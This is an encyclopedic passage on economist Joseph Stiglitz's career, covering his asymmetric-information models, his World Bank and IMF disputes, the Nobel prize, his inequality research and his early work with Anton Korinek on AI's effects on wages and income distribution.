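# Joseph Stiglitz: career, information economics, the Nobel prize and the turn to AI

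## Education, academic posts and the economics of information, 1960–1992

Joseph Stiglitz, born in Gary, Indiana, in 1943, is an American economist and a professor at Columbia University. He is best known for his work on asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, and he shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for it. He did most of this work before he went to Washington, where he chaired Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and served as chief economist of the World Bank. He then joined Columbia, and since 2017 he has also written about how artificial intelligence may affect wages and inequality.

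### Training and academic posts

Stiglitz entered Amherst College in 1960 and majored in physics until late in his third year, when he switched to economics. In *Joseph E. Stiglitz*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he explains that economics let him apply mathematics to social problems. He left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963 without a degree, which Amherst gave him later. He spent 1965–66 at Cambridge in England. Columbia Business School's *Biography* dates his MIT doctorate to 1967. Robert Solow, a leading theorist of economic growth, supervised his thesis on growth and income distribution.

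So Stiglitz worked on inequality before he turned to information. The main paper from his thesis, "The Distribution of Income and Wealth Among Individuals", appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 1969. It applied the tools economists used to study growth over time to the gap between rich and poor. The paper drew attention at first, but Stiglitz regrets that few economists followed it up.

The CV in *Joseph STIGLITZ*, a page from Japan's development agency, JICA, lists his later academic posts. After a year as assistant professor at MIT, he moved to Yale in 1967 and became a full professor there in 1970. He then held chairs at Stanford (1974–76), Oxford (1976–79) and Princeton (1979–88) before returning to Stanford in 1988. While at Yale, he also held a research fellowship in Nairobi, which the CV dates to 1969–71; his main stay there was in the summer of 1969. In 1979 the American Economic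 Association awarded him the John Bates Clark Medal, its prize for an economist under 40.

### The model under attack

The theory Stiglitz learned as a student describes households and firms trading at prices none of them controls. If everyone has perfect information and a market exists for every good and every risk, competition leads to a Pareto efficient outcome. This means that no Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, is possible. According to a second theorem, society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing money in lump sums and then leaving markets alone. Economists could therefore work on efficiency and leave questions of fairness to others.

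In his Nobel lecture, *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics, Part 1*, Stiglitz points out that the standard proofs did not even list perfect information among their assumptions. Economists knew that real information was imperfect, but they hoped that a world with slightly imperfect information would look much like one with perfect information. George Stigler of Chicago argued that information was just another cost of doing business. A 1971 result by Peter Diamond shows why that hope was fragile. If every shop charges the competitive price and walking to the next shop costs a customer one cent, any shop can add half a cent without losing customers. All the shops do so, the same reasoning applies at the new price, and prices rise until they reach the monopoly price.

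Two papers by the economists who shared the prize with Stiglitz set up the problem he worked on, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) discusses them alongside his work. In one, George Akerlof (1970) considered a market for used cars in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not, so buyers will pay no more than the average car is worth to them. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the bad cars remain. This is a case of adverse selection, in which an offer made to everyone attracts mainly the people or goods that are worst for the side making it.

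Michael Spence (1973) showed how workers, who know their own ability better than employers do, can use schooling to prove it. If school is easier for able workers, they can stay longer than others would find worthwhile. Employers then have reason to pay educated workers more, even if their schooling taught them nothing useful.

### Insurance with two kinds of customer

Stiglitz asked what the uninformed side of a market can do to learn what the other side knows. His answer was screening, in which the uninformed side offers a menu of contracts and people reveal what they know by which one they choose. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied insurance markets where customers know their own risk and insurers do not.

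The paper's argument uses diagrams, but it can also be shown with numbers. Everyone has an income of 100 and may lose 64 of it. The probability of a loss is 0.3 for high-risk people and 0.1 for low-risk people. Utility, the economist's measure of satisfaction, is the square root of income, and expected utility is its average over the two possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. The square root rises more slowly as income grows, so these people dislike risk. A low-risk person without insurance has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Insurers care only about expected profit, which competition drives to zero.

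| Policy | Cover | Price | Utility, low-risk | Utility, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | 0 | 9.600 | 8.800 |
| Full cover at the high-risk price | 64 | 19.20 | 8.989 | 8.989 |
| Full cover at the low-risk price | 64 | 6.40 | 9.675 | 9.675 |
| Small policy at the low-risk price | 10.7 | 1.07 | 9.627 | 8.989 |
| Full cover for all, if 95% are low-risk | 64 | 7.04 | 9.642 | 9.642 |
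| A rival's partial policy | 50 | 5.25 | 9.659 | 9.510 |

If insurers could tell the two groups apart, they would sell full cover to both, at 19.20 (0.3 × 64) for high-risk customers and 6.40 (0.1 × 64) for low-risk customers. Because they cannot, high-risk customers would ask for the 6.40 policy, and the insurer would lose 12.80 on each of them. The low-risk policy therefore has to offer less cover, so that high-risk customers do not want it. An insurer can raise its cover to about 10.7, at a price of about 1.07, before high-risk customers would prefer it to full cover at 19.20.

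Low-risk customers bear most of their own risk, which does not benefit high-risk customers, who pay 19.20 for full cover either way. If high-risk customers disclosed their risk, low-risk customers could have full cover too, and nobody would be worse off.

Selling one policy to everyone does not solve the problem, because a rival can draw away the low-risk customers. Suppose 95% of customers are low-risk, so that the average probability of a loss is 0.11 and full cover breaks even at a premium of 7.04. If a rival offers 50 of cover for 5.25, low-risk people prefer it (expected utility of 9.659 against 9.642) and high-risk people do not (9.510 against 9.642). The rival pays out an average of 5.00 per low-risk customer and makes a profit, while the first insurer keeps only the high-risk customers, who pay 7.04 each and cost an average of 19.20. Some rival offer will do this to any single policy,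 because low-risk people always need less compensation for giving up cover. Starting from full cover, they will accept one unit less income after a loss in exchange for about 0.11 more income otherwise, whereas high-risk people want about 0.43.

But in this market the two separate policies cannot last either. Full cover at 7.04 gives low-risk people a utility of 9.642, more than the 9.627 they get from their small policy, and high-risk people gain far more. An insurer could charge 7.20, still attract everybody, and make a profit. No equilibrium exists, because a rival can upset the separate policies with a common policy, and a common policy with one that offers partial cover. With these numbers, this happens when high-risk people make up less than about a tenth of the market. The threshold is somewhat higher if a firm may sell two policies and use its profits on one to cover its losses on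 the other.

Real insurance markets do not collapse whenever most customers are low-risk, so some part of the model must be wrong, possibly its assumption that an insurer expects rivals to leave their offers unchanged. Charles Wilson proposed that insurers foresee the withdrawal of policies that have begun to lose money. The raid at 5.25 then fails because, once the old policy is withdrawn, its high-risk customers move to the new one and average claims rise to 5.50. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought this a "peculiar halfway house" because Wilson's firms drop policies in response to a rival but never add any. They also doubted that a small competitive firm would think so far ahead.

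Later theorists changed other assumptions. Farinha Luz (2014), in *Characterization and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance*, studied a version in which firms may choose their offers at random. It has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, which matches the 1976 outcome whenever that exists. More than forty years after the 1976 paper, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018), in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, proved that an equilibrium always exists once firms and customers can decide what information to disclose. In his Nobel lecture, Stiglitz says he suspects that the main fault lies in assuming perfect competition. Customers have to search for policies and cannot be sure that an insurer will pay.

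### Loans, share prices and jobs

In the insurance model, price affects who buys. The same idea explains why prices in other markets may not reach the level at which supply equals demand.

In a 1981 paper, Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained how credit rationing can arise without a regulator or cartel imposing it. When a bank raises its interest rate, the safest borrowers drop out first. Those who stay may also take bigger gambles, a form of moral hazard, in which people change their behaviour because they are insured or cannot be observed. For example, a firm might borrow 100 and choose between a project that earns a certain 120 and a gamble with an even chance of 130 or nothing, repaying only if it has the money. At 8% interest, the firm keeps 12 from the safe project and 11 on average from the gamble, so it plays safe and the bank receives 108. At 12%, it keeps 8 from the safe project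 and 9 on average from the gamble, so it gambles and the bank receives only 56 on average. A sensible bank will therefore stay at the lower rate and ration credit, turning away some applicants who would gladly pay more.

In 1980, Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman argued that share prices cannot reflect everything anyone knows. If they did, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, because investors could learn the same information from prices for free. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect no information, and the first investor to do some would profit from it. Prices must therefore stay imperfect enough to reward research. The argument is a logical one and does not measure how wrong prices are on a given day.

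Stiglitz's work on jobs goes back to Nairobi, where he saw mass urban unemployment alongside wages well above the legal minimum. Neither unions nor the government seemed to be keeping wages that high. His explanation for why employers did not pay less was the efficiency wage, a wage set above the level that would clear the market because it makes workers more productive. Better pay may keep workers from quitting, attract more capable ones or improve morale.

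The best-known version, by Carl Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), is about effort. It assumes that employers can check on workers only occasionally and fire anyone they catch shirking. If every firm paid the same wage and jobs were plentiful, dismissal would be no punishment, because the worker could immediately get an identical job. Each firm therefore tries to pay a little more than the others. They cannot all succeed, but as wages rise together, firms hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment deters shirking, because dismissed workers can no longer easily find another job. Unemployed workers cannot get hired by offering to work for less, because employers would expect them to shirk at the lower wage. Stiglitz later used efficiency wages to explain how AI could cause unemployment.

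Stiglitz's analysis of sharecropping, also from his time in Kenya, has the same structure. A tenant who gives half the crop to the landlord in effect faces a 50% tax on effort. A fixed rent would remove the tax but leave the tenant with all the risk of a bad harvest, and a fixed wage would require the landlord to supervise the tenant's work. Sharing the crop is a compromise between the two. It also means that efficiency can't be separated from fairness, because tenants who owned their land would not face the tax.

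### Inefficiency as the normal case

This work left open whether markets do as well as anyone could, given that information is costly to obtain. Bruce Greenwald and Stiglitz argued in 1986 that in general they do not.

Their argument concerns pecuniary externalities, the effects that one person's actions have on others through prices or wages. In the textbook model these are harmless. If one household buys more bread and the price edges up, other buyers lose what bakers gain. With moral hazard, the gains and losses no longer cancel. An insurer that cannot see how careful each customer is has to base the premium on average care. Each customer ignores the tiny effect of their own carelessness on that premium, so they all take less care and all pay more. Stiglitz holds that effects like this arise wherever information is imperfect or some markets are missing, "that is always".

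Greenwald and Stiglitz found that, in principle, even a government with no better information than private firms could almost always make everybody better off. In Stiglitz's example, neither the insurer nor the state can watch people smoke, but the state can tax cigarettes and whatever people tend to buy along with them.

Richard Arnott and Stiglitz found that families, burial societies and other arrangements that arise where markets fail can make things worse. When relatives insure one another, people take more risks, so insurance companies reduce the cover they sell, and a family spreads risk less well than a company does.

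The theorem shows that a helpful intervention exists, but not how large the gain would be or whether an actual government would find the right tax and choose to levy it.

### Tests of the theory

The insurance model predicts that people who buy more cover should have more accidents, but tests of this have given mixed results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that Dahlby found some support for adverse selection in Canadian car insurance, and that Puelz and Snow found it in one car insurer's records, but that Chiappori and Salanié (2000) found no statistical support for a link between risk and cover among car owners. Bond's test on second-hand pickup trucks, a market close to Akerlof's own example, also went against the theory.

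These tests are hard to interpret, because a positive link could mean that risky drivers buy more cover or that cover makes drivers careless. The absence of a link is ambiguous too, since insurers that screen well remove part of the effect. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticise the 1976 model for letting customers differ in only one respect, when studies have found that private information has several dimensions. If cautious people both drive carefully and buy generous policies, the predicted link can disappear while the information problem remains. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) still describes insurance markets as frequently having asymmetric information, so later researchers have not dropped the premise. The car insurance results do weaken the simple version of the model, in which who buys what depends on risk alone.

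The wider theory has found more support in labour markets. Gibbons and Katz (1991) compared workers whom firms had chosen to dismiss with similar workers who lost their jobs because the whole firm closed. If other employers infer that the dismissed workers were less able, those workers should fare worse afterwards, and the data supported this prediction.

### Does the government know any better?

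The sharpest objections came from economists of the Austrian school, who follow Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. In *Information and Knowledge*, Boettke (2002) objects that models like Stiglitz's treat information as a stock of existing facts that people can pay to acquire. Boettke argues that the knowledge that matters in an economy arises only as people compete and discover what others want, so those outside the market do not have it and a planner cannot collect it in advance.

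Stiglitz accepts that governments lack information, but argues that they can improve matters even when they know no more than private firms, because they face different incentives and constraints. The cigarette tax works without anyone knowing who smokes. This answers the claim that ignorance rules out any useful intervention. It answers Boettke less fully, because the government still needs to know how people will respond to the tax in order to set its rate.

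Stiglitz took the argument to a wider audience in *Whither Socialism?*, a book based on lectures he gave in Stockholm in 1990. He contends that if the textbook model had described capitalism correctly, market socialism could have worked as well, and that its failure in Eastern Europe counts against the model. John Roemer, writing in New Left Review, thought the book's real target was the textbook model rather than market socialism. David Prychitko, reviewing it for the Cato Institute's journal, admired the theory but liked the history less. He found the practical advice ordinary (low barriers to entry, firm limits on subsidies to loss-making firms, control of inflation) and thought that Stiglitz had skipped the main political question: "How will the coercive institutions of the state be constrained?"

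Stiglitz responded by treating government as another case of asymmetric information, in which officials know things that citizens do not. In the lecture, he praises Sweden for legislating for openness two centuries earlier, and *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics, Part 2* discusses how hard it is for citizens to control their governments. Openness makes abuse easier to see, but Prychitko was asking for a different kind of protection, namely constitutional limits on what the state may do.

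## White House, World Bank, Nobel prize and inequality, 1993–2016

Stiglitz moved to Washington in 1993 to join the Council of Economic Advisers, a panel of three economists who advise the American president. He chaired it from June 1995 to February 1997 and sat in Clinton's cabinet. The Council helps the White House draw up economic policy and advises other departments on subjects such as trade, farm support, health care and pensions, but it does not run programmes or enforce laws.

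Members of the Council of Economic Advisers usually come from universities and return to them, so anyone who defends bad economics for political reasons will have to face colleagues later. Stiglitz approved of this arrangement as a partial answer to the problem of officials knowing more than the citizens they serve. He concedes that it kept members honest "typically, though not always".

Stiglitz considers the Council's main achievement in those years to be helping to define a "third way", the view that markets left alone often work badly but government cannot always correct them, so its role is important but limited. He says his research over the previous 25 years provided the intellectual foundations for this view. That research made a general case for intervention but did not show which markets to regulate. A more concrete sign of its influence is that officials debating health care by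 then routinely spoke of adverse selection and moral hazard.

He also lost arguments, often to the Treasury. Newsweek quotes his complaint in *The Roaring Nineties* (2003) that the Treasury team under Robert Rubin and Lawrence Summers "quickly shunted aside" his worries. In that book he blames the decade's financial deregulation for helping to cause the next crisis.

The book also gives an unusual explanation for why the economy recovered after Clinton cut the budget deficit in 1993. American banks held many long-term government bonds. When interest rates fell, the bonds rose in price, giving the banks more capital and making them more willing to lend. Stiglitz regarded this as a lucky accident. He did not expect budget cuts to revive a country where interest rates were rising and firms were deep in debt, a situation he was arguing about within a few years.

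### The East Asian crisis

Clinton asked Stiglitz to stay on for a second term, but he chose to become chief economist of the World Bank in February 1997. He saw little chance of further reform with Republicans in control of Congress, and he had wanted to return to development since his time in Kenya. The Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, was receptive to his ideas. According to a Taipei Times article (2005), Wolfensohn's campaign against corruption marked a shift at the Bank from shrinking the state to improving it.

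The World Bank lends for long-term development. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends, on conditions, to governments that are running out of foreign currency. Countries in trouble often needed loans from both, and the Bank tied much of its lending to the Fund's terms. Those terms usually included smaller budgets, privatisation and openness to foreign goods and capital, a package known as the Washington consensus. By custom, neither institution criticised the other in public.

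The crisis began in Thailand in July 1997. Robert Wade, a political economist at the London School of Economics, summarised Stiglitz's account of its causes in New Left Review. Countries in the region already saved 30% or more of their income and did not need foreign money, but they had opened their financial markets under international pressure, particularly from the US Treasury. Short-term loans poured into Thailand and fed a property boom. When lenders took fright, they withdrew their money, the currency collapsed and the panic spread to neighbouring countries.

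The IMF lent money on condition that governments raised interest rates and cut their budgets. High rates were meant to keep investors' money in the country and so support the currency. A falling currency could bankrupt the many firms that had borrowed in dollars. A dollar cost about 25 baht before the crisis and more than 50 at its worst, so a Thai company's million-dollar debt doubled in baht.

Stiglitz thought the high interest rates would do more damage than they prevented. For example, a firm that earns 100 a year before interest and has borrowed 500 at home pays 50 at a rate of 10% and survives, but at 25% it owes 125 and fails. If enough firms default, lenders lose from the higher rate too, as in his 1981 paper on credit rationing. A higher promised return will not bring back investors who expect widespread bankruptcy.

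Stiglitz thought that closing banks made matters worse. When a bank shuts, good firms lose their credit along with bad ones, because other lenders lack its knowledge of which are sound. In Indonesia the IMF had the government close 16 banks and made it known that more might follow. In Salon's *Silencing Joseph Stiglitz* (2000), he says that nobody should have been surprised by the run on the remaining banks, or by the riots after food and fuel subsidies were cut in a slump.

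He objected to the budget cuts because these governments had not been overspending, and cutting in a downturn reduces demand just as private spending collapses. He compared the policy to Herbert Hoover's attempts to balance the budget during the Great Depression.

Stiglitz was largely right about the budget cuts. The IMF relaxed its fiscal targets during 1998, and its staff accepted in a review the following year that the original targets had been too tight. The argument over interest rates is harder to settle. The countries that followed the Fund's advice were growing again by 1999, but so was Malaysia, which had refused an IMF programme and restricted the movement of capital instead.

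Stiglitz saw a smaller example of what he disliked about the IMF in Ethiopia. The IMF considered foreign aid unreliable and would not let the government count it as revenue, so a poor country in effect had to run a large surplus. World Bank staff found that aid to Ethiopia had been steadier than its tax receipts. Stiglitz proposed that the government spend aid as it arrived, for example by building a school when it received money for one.

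### Russia, and the IMF's reply

The argument about Russia was over the speed and order of reform. With Western encouragement, the government had sold or given away state companies quickly in the early 1990s, on the theory that private owners would want to run them well. Stiglitz argued that effective laws should have come first. Where courts and company law are weak, outside shareholders cannot see or stop what those in control are doing, and a controlling owner may gain more by stripping a company's assets than by improving it. Uchitelle (1999) reports in *World Bank Economist Felt He Had to Silence Criticism or Quit* that Stiglitz wanted the state to take the companies back and sell them again gradually, once the laws were in place.

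His favourite evidence was China, which had reformed in stages. In a speech reported in Dollars & Sense's *World Bank Bigwig Blames Economists for Bad Advice*, he said that in the decade from 1989 China's output nearly doubled while Russia's almost halved. The contrast proves less than he wanted because China began as a mostly rural country with a functioning state and millions of farmers ready to move into factories, while Russia was an industrial country whose state and trading bloc had just collapsed. Supporters of fast privatisation also argued that managers were already stealing the assets and that a slower government might have lost its chance to privatise them. Wolfensohn said publicly that his chief economist's views on Russia were "not wholly correct".

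The IMF replied most fully after Stiglitz published *Globalization and Its Discontents* in 2002, which sold more than a million copies. Kenneth Rogoff, the Fund's chief economist, criticised the book to Stiglitz's face at a launch event at the World Bank in June. He then put the criticism in writing in *An Open Letter* (Rogoff, 2002). The Mail & Guardian called the letter "unusually personal", and much of it concerns Stiglitz's arrogance and his treatment of IMF staff.

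Rogoff also made a serious economic argument. Governments go to the IMF when nobody will buy their debt and their currency is falling. They cannot spend their way out, because they would have to sell more debt or print more money, and investors are already refusing both. Some austerity is therefore unavoidable with or without the Fund, whose loans make it milder. Rogoff added that Stiglitz saw market failures everywhere and trusted governments to correct them.

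This argument is strongest for countries whose governments had borrowed too much. It fits Thailand and South Korea less well, because the reckless borrowers there were mostly private firms and banks, although rescuing the banks soon left their governments with large debts too. The Fund's economists later moved closer to Stiglitz's view on the free movement of capital. According to an article republished by Global Policy Forum, Rogoff himself co-wrote a 2003 IMF paper that found no proof that opening up to foreign finance had helped countries grow.

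### How Stiglitz left the World Bank

Stiglitz announced on 24 November 1999 that he would resign at the end of the year. He said the decision was his own. According to The New York Times' *Outspoken chief economist leaving World Bank* (1999), American officials denied seeking his removal, and a Bank spokeswoman said it had "absolutely not" forced him out. A week later, he told Uchitelle, "Rather than muzzle myself, or be muzzled, I decided to leave." His appointment was due for renewal in February, and he had meant to stay in Washington at least until June.

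Stiglitz is blunter about the cause in his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, where he writes that the US Treasury put "enormous pressure" on the Bank to silence him. Wolfensohn agreed with him on most issues but was less comfortable arguing about them in public.

Robert Wade (2000) gives a third version in *US Hegemony and the World Bank*, a longer draft of his New Left Review article. He writes that Summers, by then Treasury Secretary, would support a second term for Wolfensohn only if Stiglitz's contract was not renewed. Wolfensohn agreed, in Wade's account, and Stiglitz resigned a month before his term ended so that he could leave by choice. An article republished by Global Policy Forum attributes the same story to people inside the Bank. Wolfensohn denied any such deal.

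Neither article names a witness to the bargain, so it remains an allegation. The story is plausible because the United States in effect chooses the Bank's president. But Stiglitz also had critics inside the Bank. Wade reports that some of his own researchers complained that he treated the Bank like a travel agency, and that he received one of the lowest ratings of any senior manager in the 1999 staff survey.

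Stiglitz stayed on as a special adviser to Wolfensohn after his time as chief economist. In April 2000, a week before the spring meetings of the Bank and the Fund, he published an article in the *New Republic* saying that the IMF's handling of the crisis had "appalled" him and that the demonstrators on their way to Washington had a point. Wade says that Summers telephoned Wolfensohn in a fury and that Wolfensohn then dismissed Stiglitz. The Bank's press office maintained that the Bank had merely abolished the post. Salon reports that the announcement came while Stiglitz was travelling to Ethiopia on Bank business. It is fair to say that the Bank fired him as an adviser, though it is not known to have fired him as chief economist.

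Even economists who shared Stiglitz's views were unsure about his conduct. Kenneth Arrow, whose early work had helped build the theory of efficient markets, admired Stiglitz's research but told Uchitelle that a policy is hard to carry out when the world has heard it may soon change. Olivier Blanchard of MIT thought most economists could accept the message but that the style was getting in the way. Stiglitz replied that quiet persuasion is suitable when there is time for it, but that a crisis does not allow that time.

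### The Nobel prize and the move to Columbia

Stiglitz had been expected to return to Stanford, but Institutional Investor's *Why Joe Stiglitz transferred* (2001) reports that he accepted a tenured post at Columbia in the early summer of 2001. Columbia Magazine's *Joseph Stiglitz Wins the Nobel Prize* lists him that autumn in the economics department, the business school and the school of international affairs. He was also setting up the Initiative for Policy Dialogue there to give developing countries a source of economic advice other than the IMF and the World Bank.

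In October 2001, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded the economics prize to Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz "for their analyses of markets with asymmetric information". They shared 10 million Swedish kronor equally. The Academy cited Stiglitz's work on screening and his use of asymmetric information to explain unemployment and credit rationing, but did not mention his dispute with the IMF.

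Stiglitz made that connection himself in his prize lecture on 8 December. He suggests that governments and lenders might have avoided some of the huge mistakes in East Asia and the former communist countries if they had understood the lessons of information economics about bankruptcy and corporate governance. His larger claim is that the field changed the basic picture from which economists start. They had treated markets as efficient except in a few listed cases, but he argues that markets are "almost never Pareto efficient" and that Adam Smith's invisible hand may be invisible because it is not there. In this view, the same good can sell at several prices, and the price can stay above the cost of producing one more unit.

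The Academy described the change more modestly. In its scientific background paper, it agreed that the three laureates transformed how economists think about markets, but it presented their method as adding one realistic assumption to traditional theory. Stiglitz's models do keep much of that theory, including rational buyers and sellers and the search for an equilibrium. The conclusion changed most. An economist who opposes a policy can no longer assume that the market was efficient to begin with, and has to compare an imperfect market with an imperfect government.

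### Inequality and economic rent

After the 2008 financial crisis, Stiglitz returned to inequality, a subject of his thesis. His first large project was a commission on better ways to measure economic performance and social progress, which the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked him to chair in 2008. Amartya Sen advised the commission, and the French economist Jean-Paul Fitoussi coordinated it.

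The commission's report, published in September 2009, recommends paying less attention to total production and more to household income, wealth and how both are distributed. Whether an economy appears to be improving can depend on the measure used. If five households have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the richest household's income rises to 120 while the others lose 2 each, average income rises from 40 to 50.4 but the middle household's income falls from 40 to 38. The commission measured inequality but did not try to explain it. It also wanted statistics on health, unpaid work and the environment.

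Stiglitz's explanation in *The Price of Inequality* (2012) is that much of the income at the top is economic rent, income above what is needed to secure the work, capital or resource that earns it. If a manager would do the same job equally well for 1 million dollars and receives 5 million, the other 4 million are rent. Taking the rent away would not make anyone work or produce less. This removes the usual objection to redistribution, that more equal shares mean a smaller total. The change would still not be a Pareto improvement, because the manager loses.

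He traces these rents to rules and market power. A company with few competitors can charge more than its costs justify. Managers can influence their own pay because they know more about the business than shareholders do. Governments also give rents away directly, as when a 2003 law barred Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, from bargaining over drug prices. Stiglitz had challenged this kind of rent in the 1980s, when he worked on an unsuccessful lawsuit to stop the Reagan administration from leasing offshore oil tracts so fast that, by his estimate, taxpayers lost billions of dollars.

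These examples show that rents exist, but not what share of top incomes they make up. The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh argued in 2013 that the share is modest. They noted that top incomes had risen at the same time among lawyers, investors, athletes and the heads of large companies, and also among managers of privately held firms, whose owners can watch them closely. They thought technology that lets the best performers serve a much larger market would explain this pattern better than weak oversight by shareholders. But Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva found that top incomes rose most in the countries that cut their top tax rates most, while growth in those countries was no faster. If high earners had responded to the tax cuts by producing more, growth should have picked up. That result supports Stiglitz, though a comparison between countries cannot rule out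 other causes.

Stiglitz also claimed that inequality was slowing the recovery from the crisis. Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, so moving income to the top reduces spending. In the book he supposes that the top 1% receive 20% of national income and save a fifth of it. Moving 5 percentage points of national income from them to people who spend everything would immediately raise demand by 1 point, and by more as the money circulated.

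Paul Krugman, a fellow Nobel laureate who shares most of Stiglitz's politics, rejected this argument in January 2013. He pointed out that surveys exaggerate how much the rich save, because people base their spending on what they expect to earn over several years. For example, two people might both average 60 a year and always spend 54. In a year when one earns 90 and the other 30, a survey would show a rich person saving 40% of income and a poor one spending 24 more than they earned, although their habits are identical. Krugman added that American households overall had been saving less in the decades when inequality rose, the opposite of what the theory seems to predict. He argued that, even if the result is unattractive, an economy can reach full employment by selling yachts and personal training to the rich.

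Stiglitz partly answers the second point in his book. He argues that low interest rates and careless lending let households below the top borrow and keep spending, which hid the weakness in demand until the housing bubble burst. Later evidence is also more favorable to him on the first point, since other economists have found that people with high lifetime incomes do save more. The size of the effect on the recovery remains uncertain, but Krugman's objection does not affect the argument about rents.

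That argument became the basis of *Rewriting the Rules of the American Economy*, which Stiglitz and colleagues published in 2015 through the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank where he is chief economist. They treat inequality as the result of choices about company law, finance, taxes and labour rights made since about 1980. They therefore propose first changing how markets distribute income before tax, through stricter competition policy, tighter control of banks and executive pay, and stronger bargaining rights for workers. They also propose higher taxes at the top and more public spending on childcare and infrastructure. How much such a programme would reduce output depends on the question Kaplan and Rauh had raised, whether top incomes are rent or a reward for useful work, because only taxing the latter discourages people from doing that work.

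## The first paper on AI with Anton Korinek, 2017–2019

Stiglitz wrote his first paper on AI in 2017 with Anton Korinek, an economist at Johns Hopkins University who had been his doctoral student. Korinek came to Columbia in 2001 and, according to Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight*, took Stiglitz's first-year macroeconomics course and worked as his research assistant. Korinek's 2025 CV lists Stiglitz as the sponsor of his 2007 dissertation on dollar borrowing in emerging markets. In 2009 the two published a paper on dividend taxes. Korinek then wrote mostly about financial crises and pecuniary externalities. He told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that by 2015 he had come to expect AI to become very powerful within a couple of decades.

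### From farm machinery to AI

Stiglitz had meanwhile been asking whether technical progress can leave people poorer. *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (2012), which he wrote with Delli Gatti, Gallegati and others, traced the Great Depression to rising farm productivity. American farmers were producing more, but people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farm prices and incomes fell. Gross farm income dropped from $13.9 billion in 1929 to $6.4 billion in 1932. Farm families needed to move to the cities, but their property had also lost value, and many could not afford to move or retrain. They stayed and bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers lost their jobs. On this account, the Second World War ended the Depression partly by moving farm workers into factories and training them.

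The timing gives the theory some support, since farm prices began to fall steeply in August 1929, two months before the stock market crash. Canada also suffered as badly as countries with banking crises, although its own banks held up. But the money value of total American output fell by about 44% between 1929 and 1932, so part of the fall in farm income must have resulted from the Depression. Delli Gatti and colleagues accept that the slump worsened the fall in farm prices, and that economists disagree about what caused it.

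In *Unemployment and Innovation* (2014), Stiglitz then asked which innovations firms choose. In his model, they can direct research towards making workers or machines more productive, and more of one means less of the other. Suppose a factory's machines can turn out 100 units a day and each worker handles one unit. If research lets each worker handle 1.25 units, the factory needs only 80 workers until it buys more machines. The other 20 might find work if wages fell, but firms that pay efficiency wages will not cut them far enough, so unemployment rises. Each firm is too small to affect unemployment alone and ignores this effect. Together they choose too much labour-saving innovation, which lowers the demand for labour at a given wage.

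That result requires workers and machines to be poor substitutes for each other. If firms can easily swap one for the other, the model predicts the opposite mistake. Stiglitz cites estimates that support his case but notes that Thomas Piketty disputes them. He recommends wage subsidies and carbon taxes, and warns that very low interest rates encourage firms to replace people such as checkout clerks with machines.

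*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) cites both lines of work. It also acknowledges money from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which had helped to fund the 2014 paper, and from the Roosevelt Institute's Rewriting the Rules project. These links are documented, but it is only an inference that the earlier papers led Stiglitz to AI, or that Korinek suggested the subject.

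Korinek and Stiglitz wrote the paper for a conference in Toronto in September 2017. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in the *Introduction* to the conference book that they invited 30 leading economists to set a research agenda on AI for the next 20 years. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper that December, and it became a chapter of the book in 2019.

### Five observations

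Korinek and Stiglitz began with five observations about when technical progress benefits everyone. Economists often say that progress can make everybody better off, and the two thought this was too easy to say without also explaining how to achieve it.

The first concerns an imaginary world in which people can insure against any invention before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Suppose everyone has an income of 50, and AI would raise half of them to 90 and cut the other half to 40. Cautious people would prefer a certain 65 to that gamble, so they would all sign a contract under which each winner pays a loser 25. Everyone would then have 65 instead of 50, and they would all welcome the invention.

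This is why Korinek and Stiglitz treat compensation as a matter of efficiency. They see the 25 as the payout on an insurance policy that people would have bought if anyone had sold it, so a government that arranges the payment makes up for a missing market. Without insurance, a fall in wages is the harmful kind of pecuniary externality that Greenwald and Stiglitz described in 1986.

Stiglitz's earlier work explains why nobody sells such a policy. Insurers cannot write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers are the future winners, who know more about the technology than workers do, which leads to adverse selection. The policy would also create moral hazard, because innovators who had promised away all their gains would have little reason to work hard. Workers would also have had to buy it before anyone saw AI coming, since the premium rises as soon as the danger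 becomes plausible.

An innovator could object that nobody signed this contract. Once people know which side they are on, a transfer leaves the innovator worse off, so it is no longer a Pareto improvement. A tax may also discourage innovation, just as full insurance would. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that Bill Gates would hardly have behaved differently if he had known in advance that he would lose half of everything he earned above $10 billion. Their reply is convincing for enormous fortunes, but less so for founders who hope for a moderate return.

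The second observation is that if redistribution costs nothing, everyone can gain even without advance insurance, because the winners gain more than the losers lose, but this requires somebody to make the transfer. Korinek and Stiglitz think the Luddites, English textile workers who resisted machinery, were rational if nobody was going to compensate them. They add that where workers are a majority of voters, innovators have good reason to support redistribution.

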